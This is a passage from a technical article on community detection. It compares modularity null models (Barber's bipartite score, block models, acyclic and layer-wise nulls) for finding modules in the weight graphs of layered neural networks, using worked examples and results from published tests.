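In a real network of languages and the countries where people speak them, Lee found a jump from about 80 to 120 modules with Barber's null but not with the standard null. In networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them or disperse their seeds, Lee found no clear modules with either null. Lee judged the results by how consistently repeated searches found the same modules, which does not guarantee that the modules are correct.

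The planted modules in Arthur's networks and in this network of Lee's have equal totals on the two sides, so neither tests unbalanced modules, for which the nulls differ most. Training does not guarantee balanced modules in a weight layer. The difference between the nulls is easy to compute for any partition, so there is little reason to assume it is small.

### Finding the modules

Barber's search starts from the modularity matrix, with entries $W_{ij} - k_i d_j/m$. Singular value decomposition expresses this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with one number for every sender, one for every receiver, and a singular value for its overall size. The search divides the network into two modules by taking the pattern with the largest singular value and putting neurons with positive numbers in one module and those with negative numbers in the other.

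In the example with 30 neurons, the matrix has entries 0.8 (A to X), −0.2 (A to Y), −3.2 (B to X) and 0.8 (B to Y). B's row is −4 times A's, so the matrix has only one pattern, with numbers proportional to 1 for A, −4 for B, 4 for X and −1 for Y. A and X are positive and B and Y are negative, so the partition groups A with X and B with Y. Its Barber score of 0.08 is the highest of any partition of this network.

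For more modules, Barber proposed an algorithm called BRIM (bipartite, recursively induced modules). It has two alternating steps:

1. Keep the receivers' modules fixed. For each sender, add up its matrix entries for the receivers in each module, and move the sender to the module with the largest sum.
2. Keep the senders' modules fixed, and do the same for each receiver.

The score never decreases, so the algorithm eventually reaches a partition that neither step can improve. This may be only a local maximum. Miyauchi and Sukegawa (2013), in *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard*, proved that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, as it is for the standard score.

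The bipartite structure also limits the number of modules. Each row and column of the modularity matrix sums to zero, so the matrix's rank is less than the number of neurons in the smaller layer. The best partition needs at most one more module than the rank, so it never needs more modules than the smaller layer has neurons. For example, a weight layer from 100 neurons to 10 outputs needs at most ten modules.

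This bound is usually loose. In a network of 86 Scottish firms and 131 directors, Barber found the best partitions with roughly 20 modules. Searches that allowed many more tended to end at poorer local maxima. His adaptive version of BRIM starts with one module, doubles the number of modules allowed until the score stops rising, and then narrows down the best number by bisection.

Barber's score can still miss small modules. He expected it to have a resolution limit like that of the standard score, and *Hierarchical Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (2026) proposes an alternative score with an adjustable scale to address this. In a bipartite version of the ring of cliques, each of $N$ modules has three senders fully connected to three receivers, plus one connection to the next module. Barber's null places $20/N$ connections between neighboring modules, so with more than 20 modules,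 merging neighbors raises the score, as it did for the cliques. The standard null has the same threshold here because the modules are balanced.

### Grouping one layer by shared partners

Barber's modules contain both senders and receivers. In *Module identification in bipartite and directed networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral instead group one kind of node at a time. They call the nodes being grouped "actors" and the other nodes "teams", and put two actors in the same module if they share many teams. In a weight layer, the senders could be the actors and the receivers the teams.

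Their null gives the expected number of shared partners. Receiver $a$ has $d_a$ connections, and each comes from sender $i$ with probability $k_i/m$. There are $d_a(d_a-1)$ ordered pairs of these connections, so senders $i$ and $j$ are expected to share receiver $a$ a total of $d_a(d_a-1)k_i k_j/m^2$ times. Adding this up over all receivers and normalizing gives the score

$$Q_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{i \neq j}\left[\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_a d_a(d_a-1)} - \frac{k_i k_j}{m^2}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

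where $n_{ij}$ is the number of receivers that $i$ and $j$ really share.

This formula is for counts. With continuous weights, doubling every weight would change the balance between the two terms. Arthur uses a similar score that includes the pairs with $i = j$ and replaces $d_a(d_a-1)$ with $d_a^2$. If we also replace $n_{ij}$ with $\sum_a W_{ia}W_{ja}$, his score works for absolute weights and doesn't depend on their scale.

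The usual alternative is a projection, a network that links two actors if they share a team. An unweighted projection records only whether two actors share a team, while a weighted projection records how many they share. Guimerà and colleagues compared both with their own score on networks with four modules of 32 actors each and 128 teams of 14 actors each. They filled each place on a team with an actor from the team's home module with probability $p$, and otherwise with an actor chosen at random. The unweighted projection did worse at every level of $p$. The weighted projection and their score performed equally well, beginning to detect the modules at about $p = 0.35$ and recovering them almost perfectly from $p = 0.5$.

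The paper explains this tie by proving that the two methods are equivalent when all teams have the same size. When team sizes varied, each method did better in some cases. The unweighted projection failed completely when there were many teams, because almost every pair of actors then shared at least one. An unpruned weight layer has the same problem, since every pair of senders shares every receiver. The shared-neighbor graph that Watanabe and colleagues built is a weighted projection, which keeps more information than an unweighted one but doesn't adjust for how many connections each shared neighbor has.

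Barber's score shows which senders connect preferentially to which receivers, so it suits a search for parallel subnetworks, whose members should connect mainly to each other. The shared-partner score shows which neurons in one layer have similar connections, even if their partners don't form a group, so it could help find neurons that duplicate each other's wiring. A hidden neuron can belong to one group by its incoming connections and another by its outgoing ones.

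Barber's method and that of Guimerà and colleagues divide a well-known dataset differently. In the 1930s, ethnographers in Natchez, Mississippi recorded which of 14 social events each of 18 women attended. Barber's best partition has four modules of women and events and scores 0.346. Guimerà and colleagues found two groups of women, which match the ethnographers' own division except for one woman. The two-group consensus of 21 earlier studies has a Barber score of 0.318, only slightly below that of the four-module partition.

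### Block models

Some wiring patterns don't fit either definition well. A neuron might connect strongly to two otherwise separate groups of receivers, but Barber's score requires assigning it to one of them. *Efficiently inferring community structure in bipartite networks* (Larremore, Clauset and Jacobs, 2014) avoids this with a stochastic block model, a random network model in which the rate of connection between two nodes depends on their groups. Senders and receivers have separate groups, possibly different in number, and each pair of sender and receiver groups has its own connection rate. Fitting the model means finding the groups that make the real network most probable.

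In the version that accounts for degrees, this amounts to maximizing

$$\sum_{r,s} m_{rs}\ln\frac{m_{rs}}{\kappa_r\kappa_s}$$

where $m_{rs}$ is the number of connections between sender group $r$ and receiver group $s$, and $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_s$ are the groups' total degrees. Barber's null places $\kappa_r\kappa_s/m$ connections between the same groups, so the two methods have the same baseline. However, Barber's score rewards only an excess of connections inside modules that pair senders with receivers. The block model also takes account of deficits, and of every combination of groups.

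Larremore and colleagues ran a difficult test on a network with 300 nodes of one kind, divided into three groups, and 700 of the other kind, divided into two. In the planted pattern, one of the three groups connected to the first of the two, another connected to the second, and the third connected equally to both. Node degrees also varied. The bipartite model with degree correction recovered the groups of the 700 nodes once the planted pattern made up more than about a third of the mixture of pattern and noise. Block models fitted to projections found no groups, even without noise. Maximizing modularity on a projection recovered the groups only partly and inconsistently.

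Building in the rule that nodes of the same kind never connect helps block models, as it does modularity. An ordinary block model has to infer this rule from the data. On a network of malaria genes and the substrings they share, it kept the two kinds of node in separate groups in only 8 of 2,000 runs. The bipartite model always keeps them separate, and it ran about three times as fast.

The model requires the user to choose the number of groups on each side, although a later Bayesian version infers these numbers and improves the resolution limit by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The model also treats connections as counts, so continuous weights require a threshold or a different probability distribution. Watanabe and colleagues used a threshold when they applied a similar idea to neural networks, grouping the neurons in each layer by how likely they were to connect to neurons in the layers before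 and after.

### Directed networks as bipartite networks

Bipartite methods also apply to any directed network. Guimerà and colleagues replace each node with two copies, one for its outgoing connections and one for its incoming connections. In their 24-node example, outgoing connections divide the nodes into 1–12 and 13–24, while incoming connections divide them into 1–6 with 13–18 and 7–12 with 19–24. Grouping the two kinds of copies separately recovered both divisions, while ignoring direction recovered neither.

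*Evolutionary method for finding communities in bipartite networks* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) applies Barber's score to such a doubled network. If both copies of each node must be in the same module, the score equals Leicht and Newman's directed score. *Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity* (Cionca, Chan and Van De Ville, 2025) drops this requirement and pairs each group of senders with a group of receivers. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, one pair runs from sensory neurons in the body to a few key interneurons in the head, and another runs from those interneurons to motor neurons in the body.

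In a layered network, doubling the nodes produces a separate bipartite network for each weight layer, because a hidden neuron receives in one weight layer and sends in the next. Barber's null on the doubled network still allows connections from any sender to any receiver, including receivers in other weight layers. In the uniform stack with three weight layers, we can form modules by pairing each layer of senders with the next layer of receivers. All of the real weight then lies inside the modules, but only a third of the expected weight does, so the score is 2/3 even though the network has no structure beyond its layers. With $D$ weight layers the score is $1 - 1/D$, which equals the share of impossible connections in the directed null.

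## A null model for the whole stack of layers

Barber's null suits a single weight layer because it places expected connections only where real ones can occur. A deeper network needs a null that does this for every weight layer at once. One shortcut is to apply Barber's formula to the whole network as it stands.

### Colouring odd and even layers

If we colour the neuron layers alternately red and blue, every connection joins a red neuron to a blue one, so the network is bipartite at any depth and Barber's formula applies. In the uniform stack with four neuron layers, the layers have total degrees of 1, 2, 2 and 1 in units of $n^2$. The first and third layers therefore have 1/3 and 2/3 of the red degree, and the second and fourth have 2/3 and 1/3 of the blue degree. Multiplying a red layer's share by a blue layer's share gives the expected share of the total weight between those two layers.

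| Neuron layers | Real share | Odd-even null |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Second and third | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Third and fourth | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| First and fourth | 0 | 1/9 |

Under Barber's null, splitting the stack between its second and third layers keeps 2/3 of the real weight and 4/9 of the expected weight inside the modules, so $Q = 2/9$. This is worse than the 1/6 from the standard null, although only a ninth of the expected weight now falls on impossible pairs. The rest of the error comes from the middle weight layer, which gets 4/9 of the expected weight instead of 1/3. Barber's null preserves each neuron's total degree but not how that degree divides into incoming and outgoing connections. A neuron in the second layer receives $n$ connections and sends $n$ in the real network, but under the null it receives $2n/3$ and sends $4n/3$ on average.

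The impossible share grows with depth as $(1-2/D)^2$, reaching 77% at $D = 16$. For a given partition, Barber's odd-even score is never lower than the standard score, so any deep stack with an inflated standard score has an odd-even score at least as high.

Treating each neuron layer as a separate set of nodes doesn't solve the problem either. The survey *Metrics for Community Analysis* (2016) describes scores for n-partite networks, whose nodes fall into n sets with no connections inside any set. With layers as the sets, the null model excludes connections within a layer but still allows them between the first layer and the third.

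### The layer-wise null

The remedy is to keep incoming and outgoing connections separate and to randomize each weight layer by itself. Let $m_\ell$ be the total weight of weight layer $\ell$, so that the $D$ totals add up to $m$. Within each weight layer, rejoin the outgoing and incoming halves of connections at random, as the directed null does for the whole network. Each of neuron $i$'s $k_i^{\text{out}}$ outgoing halves then joins neuron $j$ with probability $k_j^{\text{in}}/m_\ell$, so

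$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,k_j^{\text{in}}}{m_\ell} & \text{if weight layer } \ell \text{ runs from } i\text{'s layer to } j\text{'s}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Summing $P_{ij}$ over all receivers gives $k_i^{\text{out}}$, and summing over all senders gives $k_j^{\text{in}}$, so the null preserves every neuron's outgoing and incoming strength. Leicht and Newman's directed null uses $m$ in place of $m_\ell$. Compared with that null, the layer-wise null multiplies the expected weight of each permitted pair by $m/m_\ell$, which is $D$ in a uniform stack, and sets the expected weight of every other pair to zero.

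The resulting score is an average of bipartite scores. Every pair of neurons with any real or expected weight belongs to exactly one weight layer, so we can split the sum in $Q$ by weight layer, and then multiply and divide each part by $m_\ell$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in\ell}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}k_j^{\text{in}}}{m_\ell}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\frac{m_\ell}{m}\,Q_\ell$$

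Here $(i,j)\in\ell$ means that weight layer $\ell$ can connect $i$ to $j$, and $Q_\ell$ is Barber's score for that weight layer alone.

In a fully connected stack with equal weights, $P_{ij} = W_{ij}$ for every permitted pair, so every partition scores exactly 0, even when the layers have different widths. The autoencoder with layers of 100, 20, 20 and 100 neurons, which scored 0.41 under the standard null, scores 0 under this one.

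A partition whose modules consist of whole neuron layers scores 0, whatever the network's weights. Each weight layer then lies either entirely inside a module or entirely between two modules, so its real and expected shares inside modules are equal (both 1 or both 0). A search for parallel subnetworks requires this, but it also means that the score cannot detect successive stages in the network, even if training produced them.

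The null also removes the advantage of cutting crosswise through parallel subnetworks. Cutting every module at the same weight layer sets that layer's $Q_\ell$ to 0, which lowers the total if $Q_\ell$ was positive. The table compares partitions of two equal subnetworks, first with no connections between them and then with 20% of each neuron's weight going to the other subnetwork.

| Network | Partition | Standard score | Layer-wise score |
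|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, $D = 5$ | The two subnetworks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate, $D = 5$ | Each subnetwork cut in half | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 20% shared, $D = 15$ | The two subnetworks | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% shared, $D = 15$ | Each subnetwork cut into three | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 20% shared, $D = 15$ | Four blocks of whole layers | 0.55 | 0 |

In the six-neuron network from the introduction, the layer-wise null places no weight between $x_1$ and $y_1$. The two chains score 2/9 in the first weight layer, which has three connections, and 1/2 in the second, which has two. The total is $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{9} + \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$, slightly more than the 0.30 from the standard null.

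The score can be calculated separately for each weight layer, but the modules must be searched for jointly, because each hidden neuron belongs to two weight layers and must have the same module in both. Suppose inputs $A$ and $B$ feed four hidden neurons, $A$ the first two and $B$ the last two. The first and third hidden neurons connect to output $X$, and the other two to output $Y$. All eight connections have weight 1. Each weight layer alone has a partition that scores 0.5, but the two partitions group the hidden neurons differently, and the best score for the whole network is 0.3125.

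### Searching one layer at a time

Barber's algorithm for a single weight layer, BRIM, extends directly to this score. Fix the modules of every neuron layer except one. For each neuron $i$ in the remaining layer and each module $c$, calculate

$$T_{ic} = \sum_{j\in c,\;\text{previous layer}}\left(W_{ji} - \frac{k_j^{\text{out}}k_i^{\text{in}}}{m_\ell}\right) + \sum_{j\in c,\;\text{next layer}}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}k_j^{\text{in}}}{m_{\ell+1}}\right)$$

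where weight layer $\ell$ enters neuron $i$ and weight layer $\ell+1$ leaves it. Then move each neuron to the module with the highest $T_{ic}$. Neurons in the same layer don't affect each other's $T_{ic}$, because the score has no terms for pairs within a layer. Moving them all at once is therefore safe, and the score never falls. The search sweeps up and down the network until no neuron moves.

Although the odd-even colouring failed as a null model, it is useful for the search. Layers of the same parity never interact, so the search can update all odd layers together and then all even ones. This is BRIM with the layer-wise expected weights in place of Barber's.

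In the six-neuron network, we start with each input in its own module and the later layers unassigned. Neuron $h_1$ has a $T$ of 1/3 for the module of $x_1$ and −1/3 for that of $x_2$, so it joins $x_1$. Neuron $h_2$ joins $x_2$, where its $T$ is 1/3. Its $T$ for the module of $x_1$ is −1/3, because the null model places 4/3 of a connection between $x_1$ and $h_2$ and the real network has only one. The outputs then join the modules of their hidden neurons, so a single forward pass finds the two chains. This partition is the best possible because it has the highest score in each weight layer separately.

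In larger networks the search can stop at a local maximum, so the starting point matters. If all neurons start in one module, no single move raises the score, because moving any neuron to an empty module leaves it at 0. In the network of Scottish firms in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, BRIM reached a score of 0.40 when all directors began in one module and 0.57 when each began in a separate module. Random starts did better than both. Merging modules, as Speidel and colleagues do, would also help here. After moving single nodes, they try merging the smallest module with each module connected to it and keep the best merger if it raises the score. They run the whole procedure ten times.

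Existing programs can also maximize the layer-wise score if they let users change the null. *The Multilayer Nature of Ecological Networks* (2015) uses GenLouvain, a version of the Louvain method for stacked networks. The paper's networks link hosts to parasites, so it replaces GenLouvain's standard null with a bipartite one for each network in the stack.

### The same null from research on acyclic networks

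The layer-wise null is also a special case of a null for networks without directed cycles. Karrer and Newman (2009) proposed a random graph for such networks in *Random acyclic networks* and developed it further in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*. Both papers mention feedforward neural networks as an example. Karrer and Newman argue that an order among the nodes defines these networks, and that the lack of cycles follows from it. For example, a paper can cite only earlier papers, so citations cannot form a loop.

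Their null model keeps the order of the nodes and each node's incoming and outgoing degrees. It joins outgoing and incoming half-links at random, with every allowed matching equally likely. Speidel and colleagues extended the model to let several nodes share a position in the order, which they call a layer. Their links run from higher-numbered layers to lower ones, so to apply their formulas to a neural network we number its layers backward from the output.

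The formula for the expected links uses two counts for each layer $\ell$:

- $\mu_\ell$ is the number of links that run from layer $\ell$ or above to the layers below $\ell$.
- $\lambda_\ell$ is the number of those links that start above layer $\ell$, and so skip it.

Now follow one incoming half of node $i$ upwards. It connects to the layer just above $i$ unless its link skips that layer, which happens with probability $\lambda/\mu$ for that layer. To reach node $j$, the link must skip every layer in between and then start at $j$, which has $k_j^{\text{out}}$ of the $\mu_{\ell_j}$ available outgoing halves. Multiplying these probabilities by the $k_i^{\text{in}}$ incoming halves of node $i$ gives the expected number of links from $j$ to $i$:

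$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_j^{\text{out}}\,k_i^{\text{in}}}{\mu_{\ell_j}}\prod_{\ell_i<\ell<\ell_j}\frac{\lambda_\ell}{\mu_\ell}$$

In a layered network no connection skips a layer, so every $\lambda_\ell$ is 0. If $i$ and $j$ are two or more layers apart, the product includes at least one of these zeros, so $P_{ij} = 0$. If they are in adjacent layers, the product has no factors and equals 1, while $\mu_{\ell_j}$ is the total weight between the two layers. The formula therefore reduces to the layer-wise null. Splitting the network into separate weight layers also has a precedent in Karrer and Newman, who note that if no link skips a node, the parts of the network before and after it can be treated independently, with the node belonging to both.

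The null model must allow several neurons per layer. Karrer and Newman's original null puts every node at its own position, so the two hidden neurons of the six-neuron network would need an arbitrary order. Suppose we list the neurons as $y_1, y_2, h_1, h_2, x_1, x_2$ and let connections run only from later to earlier entries. The outgoing half of $h_1$ joins one of the two outputs. The outgoing half of $h_2$ is then equally likely to join the other output or $h_1$, so the expected number of connections between $h_2$ and $h_1$ is one half, even though they are in the same layer.

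The layers should also come from the architecture. When a network has no given layers, researchers often infer them by repeatedly removing all nodes without outgoing links. The first nodes removed form the lowest layer. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) uses this procedure to number the nodes, then rewires the network while keeping each node's number of inputs and outputs. In a pruned neural network, the procedure would put a hidden neuron that has lost its outgoing connections in the same layer as the outputs. The neuron's incoming connections might then wrongly appear to skip layers.

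*Making Communities Show Respect for Order* (Vasiliauskaite and Evans, 2020) uses the order to find groups of nodes with no path between them, such as papers that appeared independently at the same time. The nodes in a group should share more neighbours than expected under a configuration model of shared neighbours. In a layered network, neurons can share senders or receivers only within their own layer, so this method would find groups of similarly connected neurons in one layer instead of parallel subnetworks. Its null still pools the layers, so in a network with ten equal layers of weights, two equal groups in the same layer would merge once more than 5% of that layer's shared neighbours were shared between the groups. With a separate null for each layer, the threshold would be 50%.

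### Skip connections

Many modern networks have skip connections, which bypass one or more layers. Such networks are feedforward but not layered, in the terminology of *Critical Organization of p-Adic Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Skip connections make some $\lambda_\ell$ positive, and the acyclic null model then differs from the layer-wise one.

For example, suppose the uniform stack with four neuron layers also has a skip connection linking every input to every output, with the same total weight as each of the three ordinary weight layers. The skip connection and the three weight layers then each have 1/4 of the total weight.

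| Neuron layers | Real share | Acyclic null |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second to third | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Third to fourth | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First to fourth | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| First to third | 0 | 1/8 |
| Second to fourth | 0 | 1/8 |

A quarter of the expected weight falls on two pairs of layers that the architecture does not connect. Grouping the first layer with the fourth, and the second with the third, gives a score of $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$. The network has no modules beyond its wiring plan, so these groups are false modules of the same kind that the standard null produces in the plain stack.

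Narimanzadeh, Hiraoka and Kivelä (2025), in *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection*, fix the total number of links between each pair of blocks. A block can be any set of nodes known in advance, such as a neuron layer. If $L_{rs}$ is the number of links from block $r$ to block $s$, and $K_r^{\text{out}}$ and $K_s^{\text{in}}$ are the total outgoing degree of $r$ and incoming degree of $s$, then for a node $i$ in block $r$ and a node $j$ in block $s$

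$$P_{ij} = L_{rs}\cdot\frac{k_i^{\text{out}}}{K_r^{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{k_j^{\text{in}}}{K_s^{\text{in}}}$$

In a layered network, $L_{rs}$, $K_r^{\text{out}}$ and $K_s^{\text{in}}$ all equal $m_\ell$ for adjacent layers, so this null model is the same as the layer-wise one. In the example with the skip connection, it gives every partition a score of 0.

This null still uses each neuron's total outgoing strength. If some neurons send most of their weight through the skip connection and others send most of it to the next layer, that difference counts as structure. A stricter option is to give every weight matrix, including those that skip layers, its own bipartite null. This makes the score an average of Barber scores again.

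In residual networks, which add a layer's input to a later layer's output, many skip connections copy each value unchanged. In the graph, such a connection links each of $n$ neurons to its own counterpart with weight 1. Making each linked pair a module gives a bipartite score of $1 - 1/n$, which is nearly 1 even before training. If the graph included these fixed links, its modularity score would therefore mostly reflect the copying.

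### Tests on citation, gene and ant networks

Speidel and colleagues tested how much the choice of null matters. In each of eight acyclic networks, they searched for the partitions with the highest undirected, directed and acyclic scores, then compared the acyclic scores of those partitions. If ignoring the order did harm, the undirected and directed searches should find partitions with lower acyclic scores than the acyclic search does.

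The two largest networks contained about 345,000 and 351,000 citations between physics preprints from 1993 to 2003. Each publication date was a layer. A third network had 456 links between 328 operons (groups of genes that switch on together) in the bacterium *E. coli*. The other five networks, with 20 to 70 ants each, recorded which workers attacked which in ant colonies. For the *E. coli* and ant networks, the researchers inferred four to eight layers by repeatedly removing nodes without outgoing links.

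The researchers searched all networks with a spectral method, which repeatedly splits groups in two using the leading eigenvector of a matrix of real minus expected links. They also ran the Louvain method with the undirected null, and for the ants they tried to find the exact maximum by integer programming. The table uses the exact results where both searches finished, and the spectral results otherwise. The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of node pairs that both partitions group together divided by the number that at least one of them does.

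| Network | Acyclic score, undirected search | Acyclic score, acyclic search | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, phenomenology | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.41 |
| Citations, theory | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.29 |
| *E. coli* | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.67 |
| Ants, colony 1 (exact) | 0.363 | 0.366 | 0.82 |
| Ants, colony 2 (exact) | 0.395 | 0.395 | 1.00 |
| Ants, colony 3 | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.28 |
| Ants, colony 4 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.59 |
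| Ants, colony 6 (exact) | 0.352 | 0.361 | 0.34 |

The undirected search lost at most 6% of the acyclic score, in colony 3. In the theory citations and in *E. coli*, its partition had a slightly higher acyclic score than the acyclic search's partition, which is possible because the spectral method is approximate. In the phenomenology citations, the Louvain method had the highest score, 0.729. The directed search gave similar results, with acyclic scores of 0.726 and 0.621 in the citation networks and 0.694 in *E. coli*. The paper concludes that using undirected methods on acyclic networks "may be practically innocuous".

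Respecting the order can raise the score of a given partition. The best undirected partition of colony 1 scores 0.329 with the undirected null, 0.340 with the directed one and 0.363 with the acyclic one. The two chains in the six-neuron network show the same pattern.

The overlaps are less reassuring than the scores. In colony 6 the undirected search lost only 2% of the score, but the two partitions agreed on only about a third of the pairs that either grouped together. Some of the disagreement across these networks has nothing to do with the null, since Speidel and colleagues point out that a random search can return quite different partitions when repeated on one network, with reported overlaps between 0.5 and 0.9. In colony 6, however, both partitions are exact maxima, so random variation in the search cannot explain the difference. Researchers could ignore the order in these networks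 if they only report $Q$, but this would not be safe if they interpret the modules.

### Why adjacent layers are a harder case

The networks in these tests don't restrict links to adjacent layers, the constraint that causes most of the trouble in neural networks. Two papers with different dates can nearly always be linked, so with thousands of dates the undirected null places almost none of its expected links on impossible pairs. In a uniform neural network with 16 weight layers, it places 88% of them on impossible pairs. Speidel and colleagues do describe a network with the adjacent-layer constraint, made by copying every node at each time step and linking each step to the next, but none of their tests uses one.

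Their test gives a very different result in the two-subnetwork example with $D = 15$ and 20% sharing. Of the partitions in the earlier table, the four blocks of layers have the highest standard score. Their layer-wise score is 0, compared with 0.30 for the two subnetworks, so the blocks' entire standard score comes from ignoring the architecture.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues found similar failures in simulated networks with known modules. In one experiment, they divided each of 200 time layers equally between two planted modules. Each node had on average eight links within its module and four to the other, and links became rarer with distance in time according to a power law. They then used each null to find the best division into two modules. The directed null did no better than random labelling at any exponent they tried, because it split the network into an older and a younger block of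 layers. The block null recovered the planted modules at every exponent, while the acyclic null failed when long links were more common.

The rule for blocks of layers explains the directed null's result. A third of the links run between the planted modules, so the correct division scores $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. A division into older and younger halves scores more than this if fewer than about 42% of links cross the midpoint in time, and far fewer cross it when most links are short.

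In a second experiment, closer to a neural network, links joined only adjacent time layers, except for some between the first and last layers. Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared the planted division with a wrong one that grouped the first and last quarters of the network together and the middle half separately. The directed and acyclic nulls gave the wrong division the higher score, most clearly when the planted modules were only slightly separated. The block null always gave the planted division the higher score. The acyclic null failed for the same reason as in the stack with a skip connection. A few long links make every $\lambda_\ell$ positive, and the null then spreads those links over all intermediate distances.

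The acyclic null assumes that links become exponentially rarer with distance. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits physics and computer science citations well for papers from before 2000, but a power law fits better for the last decade. This may be part of why the acyclic null did well on citations from 1993 to 2003. In 13,361 newer citation networks, each combining two subfields, the block null's advantage in recovering the subfields was larger when the subfields were more distinct. The subfield labels are an imperfect test because the classifier that assigned them also used citations.

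The acyclic, block and layer-wise nulls are identical for a plain layered network, so the choice among them matters only when a network has skip connections. The experiments give good reason to avoid the directed null in both kinds of network.

### Layers of different total weight

The layer-wise score weights each $Q_\ell$ by its share of the total weight, $m_\ell/m$, so every connection counts equally if connections are unweighted. With real-valued weights, the shares can be arbitrary because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

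The reason is the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. We can therefore multiply all the weights and biases entering a hidden layer by $a$ and divide all the weights leaving it by $a$ without changing the network's outputs. Each $Q_\ell$ also stays the same, because the real and expected weights in a layer change by the same factor. But this rescaling multiplies $m_\ell$ by $a$ and divides $m_{\ell+1}$ by $a$.

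For example, suppose a partition of a network with two equally heavy weight layers has $Q_1 = 0.1$ and $Q_2 = 0.5$, for a total of 0.30. With $a = 10$ the total falls to 0.104, and with $a = 0.1$ it rises to 0.496. In a deeper network, rescaling every hidden layer can produce any set of positive shares. The score of a fixed partition can therefore take any value between the lowest and highest $Q_\ell$.

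Rescaling can change the best partition too. In the network with inputs $A$ and $B$ and outputs $X$ and $Y$, multiplying the first weight matrix by 1.5 and dividing the second by 1.5 gives the first weight layer 69% of the weight. The best partition then groups the hidden neurons entirely by their inputs. If we instead divide the first matrix by 1.5 and multiply the second by 1.5, the best partition groups them by their outputs.

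The standard null is even more vulnerable because it also pools the weights across layers to calculate the expected connections. Soligo and colleagues, for example, define $m$ as the sum of the weights in all layers. In the uniform stack with three weight layers, multiplying the outer two by 3 and dividing the middle one by 9 leaves the function unchanged but raises the standard score for splitting the stack in the middle from 0.17 to 0.48. The layer-wise score stays at 0.

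One solution is to weight all layers equally:

$$Q_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{\ell=1}^{D} Q_\ell$$

Averaging the $Q_\ell$ equally is the same as dividing each weight matrix by its total before building the graph, so rescaling whole layers no longer matters. However, a small layer then counts as much as a large one. In the autoencoder, the middle weight layer has 1/11 of the connections but would determine a third of the score. Weighting each layer by its number of connections avoids both problems, unless the network was pruned with one threshold for all layers, because rescaling a layer then changes which of its weights exceed the threshold. With either average, reporting each $Q_\ell$ separately shows whether one layer is responsible for the result.

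Training with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights removes the ambiguity if it reaches a minimum. Rescaling a hidden neuron by $a$ leaves its effect on the outputs unchanged and makes its share of the penalty $a k^{\text{in}} + k^{\text{out}}/a$. At a minimum, this share must be lowest at $a = 1$, which requires $k^{\text{in}} = k^{\text{out}}$. Summing over the neurons in a hidden layer gives $m_\ell = m_{\ell+1}$, so every weight layer has the same total, and weighting layers by $m_\ell$ is the same as weighting them equally. Networks trained with other penalties, or later fine-tuned without a penalty, may not have this balance.

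Equal weighting doesn't protect against rescaling a single neuron. In the six-neuron network, multiply the weights entering $h_2$ by $a$ and divide the weight leaving it by $a$. The two chains then have

$$Q_1 = \frac{2a}{(1+2a)^2}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2a}{(1+a)^2}$$

The equally weighted score falls from 0.36 at $a = 1$ to 0.11 at $a = 10$. With $a = 10$, $h_2$ receives 20/21 of the weight in the first weight layer, half of it from each input, so the division into chains scores barely above chance there. In the second weight layer, the first chain has 10/11 of the weight, so the null model already places most of the weight inside that chain.

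We can remove this freedom by rescaling every hidden neuron to a common standard before scoring. For example, starting with the first hidden layer, we can divide each neuron's incoming weights by their total strength and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Networks that differ only by such rescaling then get the same score. The choice of standard still matters, because fixing each neuron's outgoing strength instead would generally give a different score.

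## Treating weight matrices as coupled slices

The layer-wise score assigns every hidden neuron to a single module, even if its incoming and outgoing connections suggest different ones. Multislice modularity allows a different module for each set of connections, but adds a bonus to the score when the two modules are the same. This lets researchers test whether the modules in successive weight matrices match.

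### The multislice formula

Mucha and colleagues developed the score for networks that change over time or contain several kinds of tie. One of their examples is voting in the US Senate from 1789 to 2008. Each two-year Congress is a slice, in which the links between senators show how similarly they voted. A senator who served in two consecutive Congresses has a copy in each slice, and a coupling of weight $\omega$ joins the copies. The score is

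$$Q = \frac{1}{2\mu}\sum_{i,j,s,r}\Big[\left(A_{ijs} - P_{ijs}\right)\delta_{sr} + \omega_{isr}\,\delta_{ij}\Big]\,\delta(c_{is}, c_{jr})$$

The first term is ordinary modularity, which compares the actual weights $A_{ijs}$ in each slice $s$ with the weights $P_{ijs}$ expected under that slice's own null model. The factor $\delta_{sr}$ is 1 when $s$ and $r$ are the same slice and 0 otherwise, so this term compares nodes only within a slice.

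The second term is the reward for consistency. $\omega_{isr}$ equals $\omega$ if a coupling joins the copies of node $i$ in slices $s$ and $r$, and 0 otherwise. The module of node $i$ in slice $s$ is $c_{is}$, and the reward counts only if both copies have the same module. The total weight of all connections and couplings is $\mu$.

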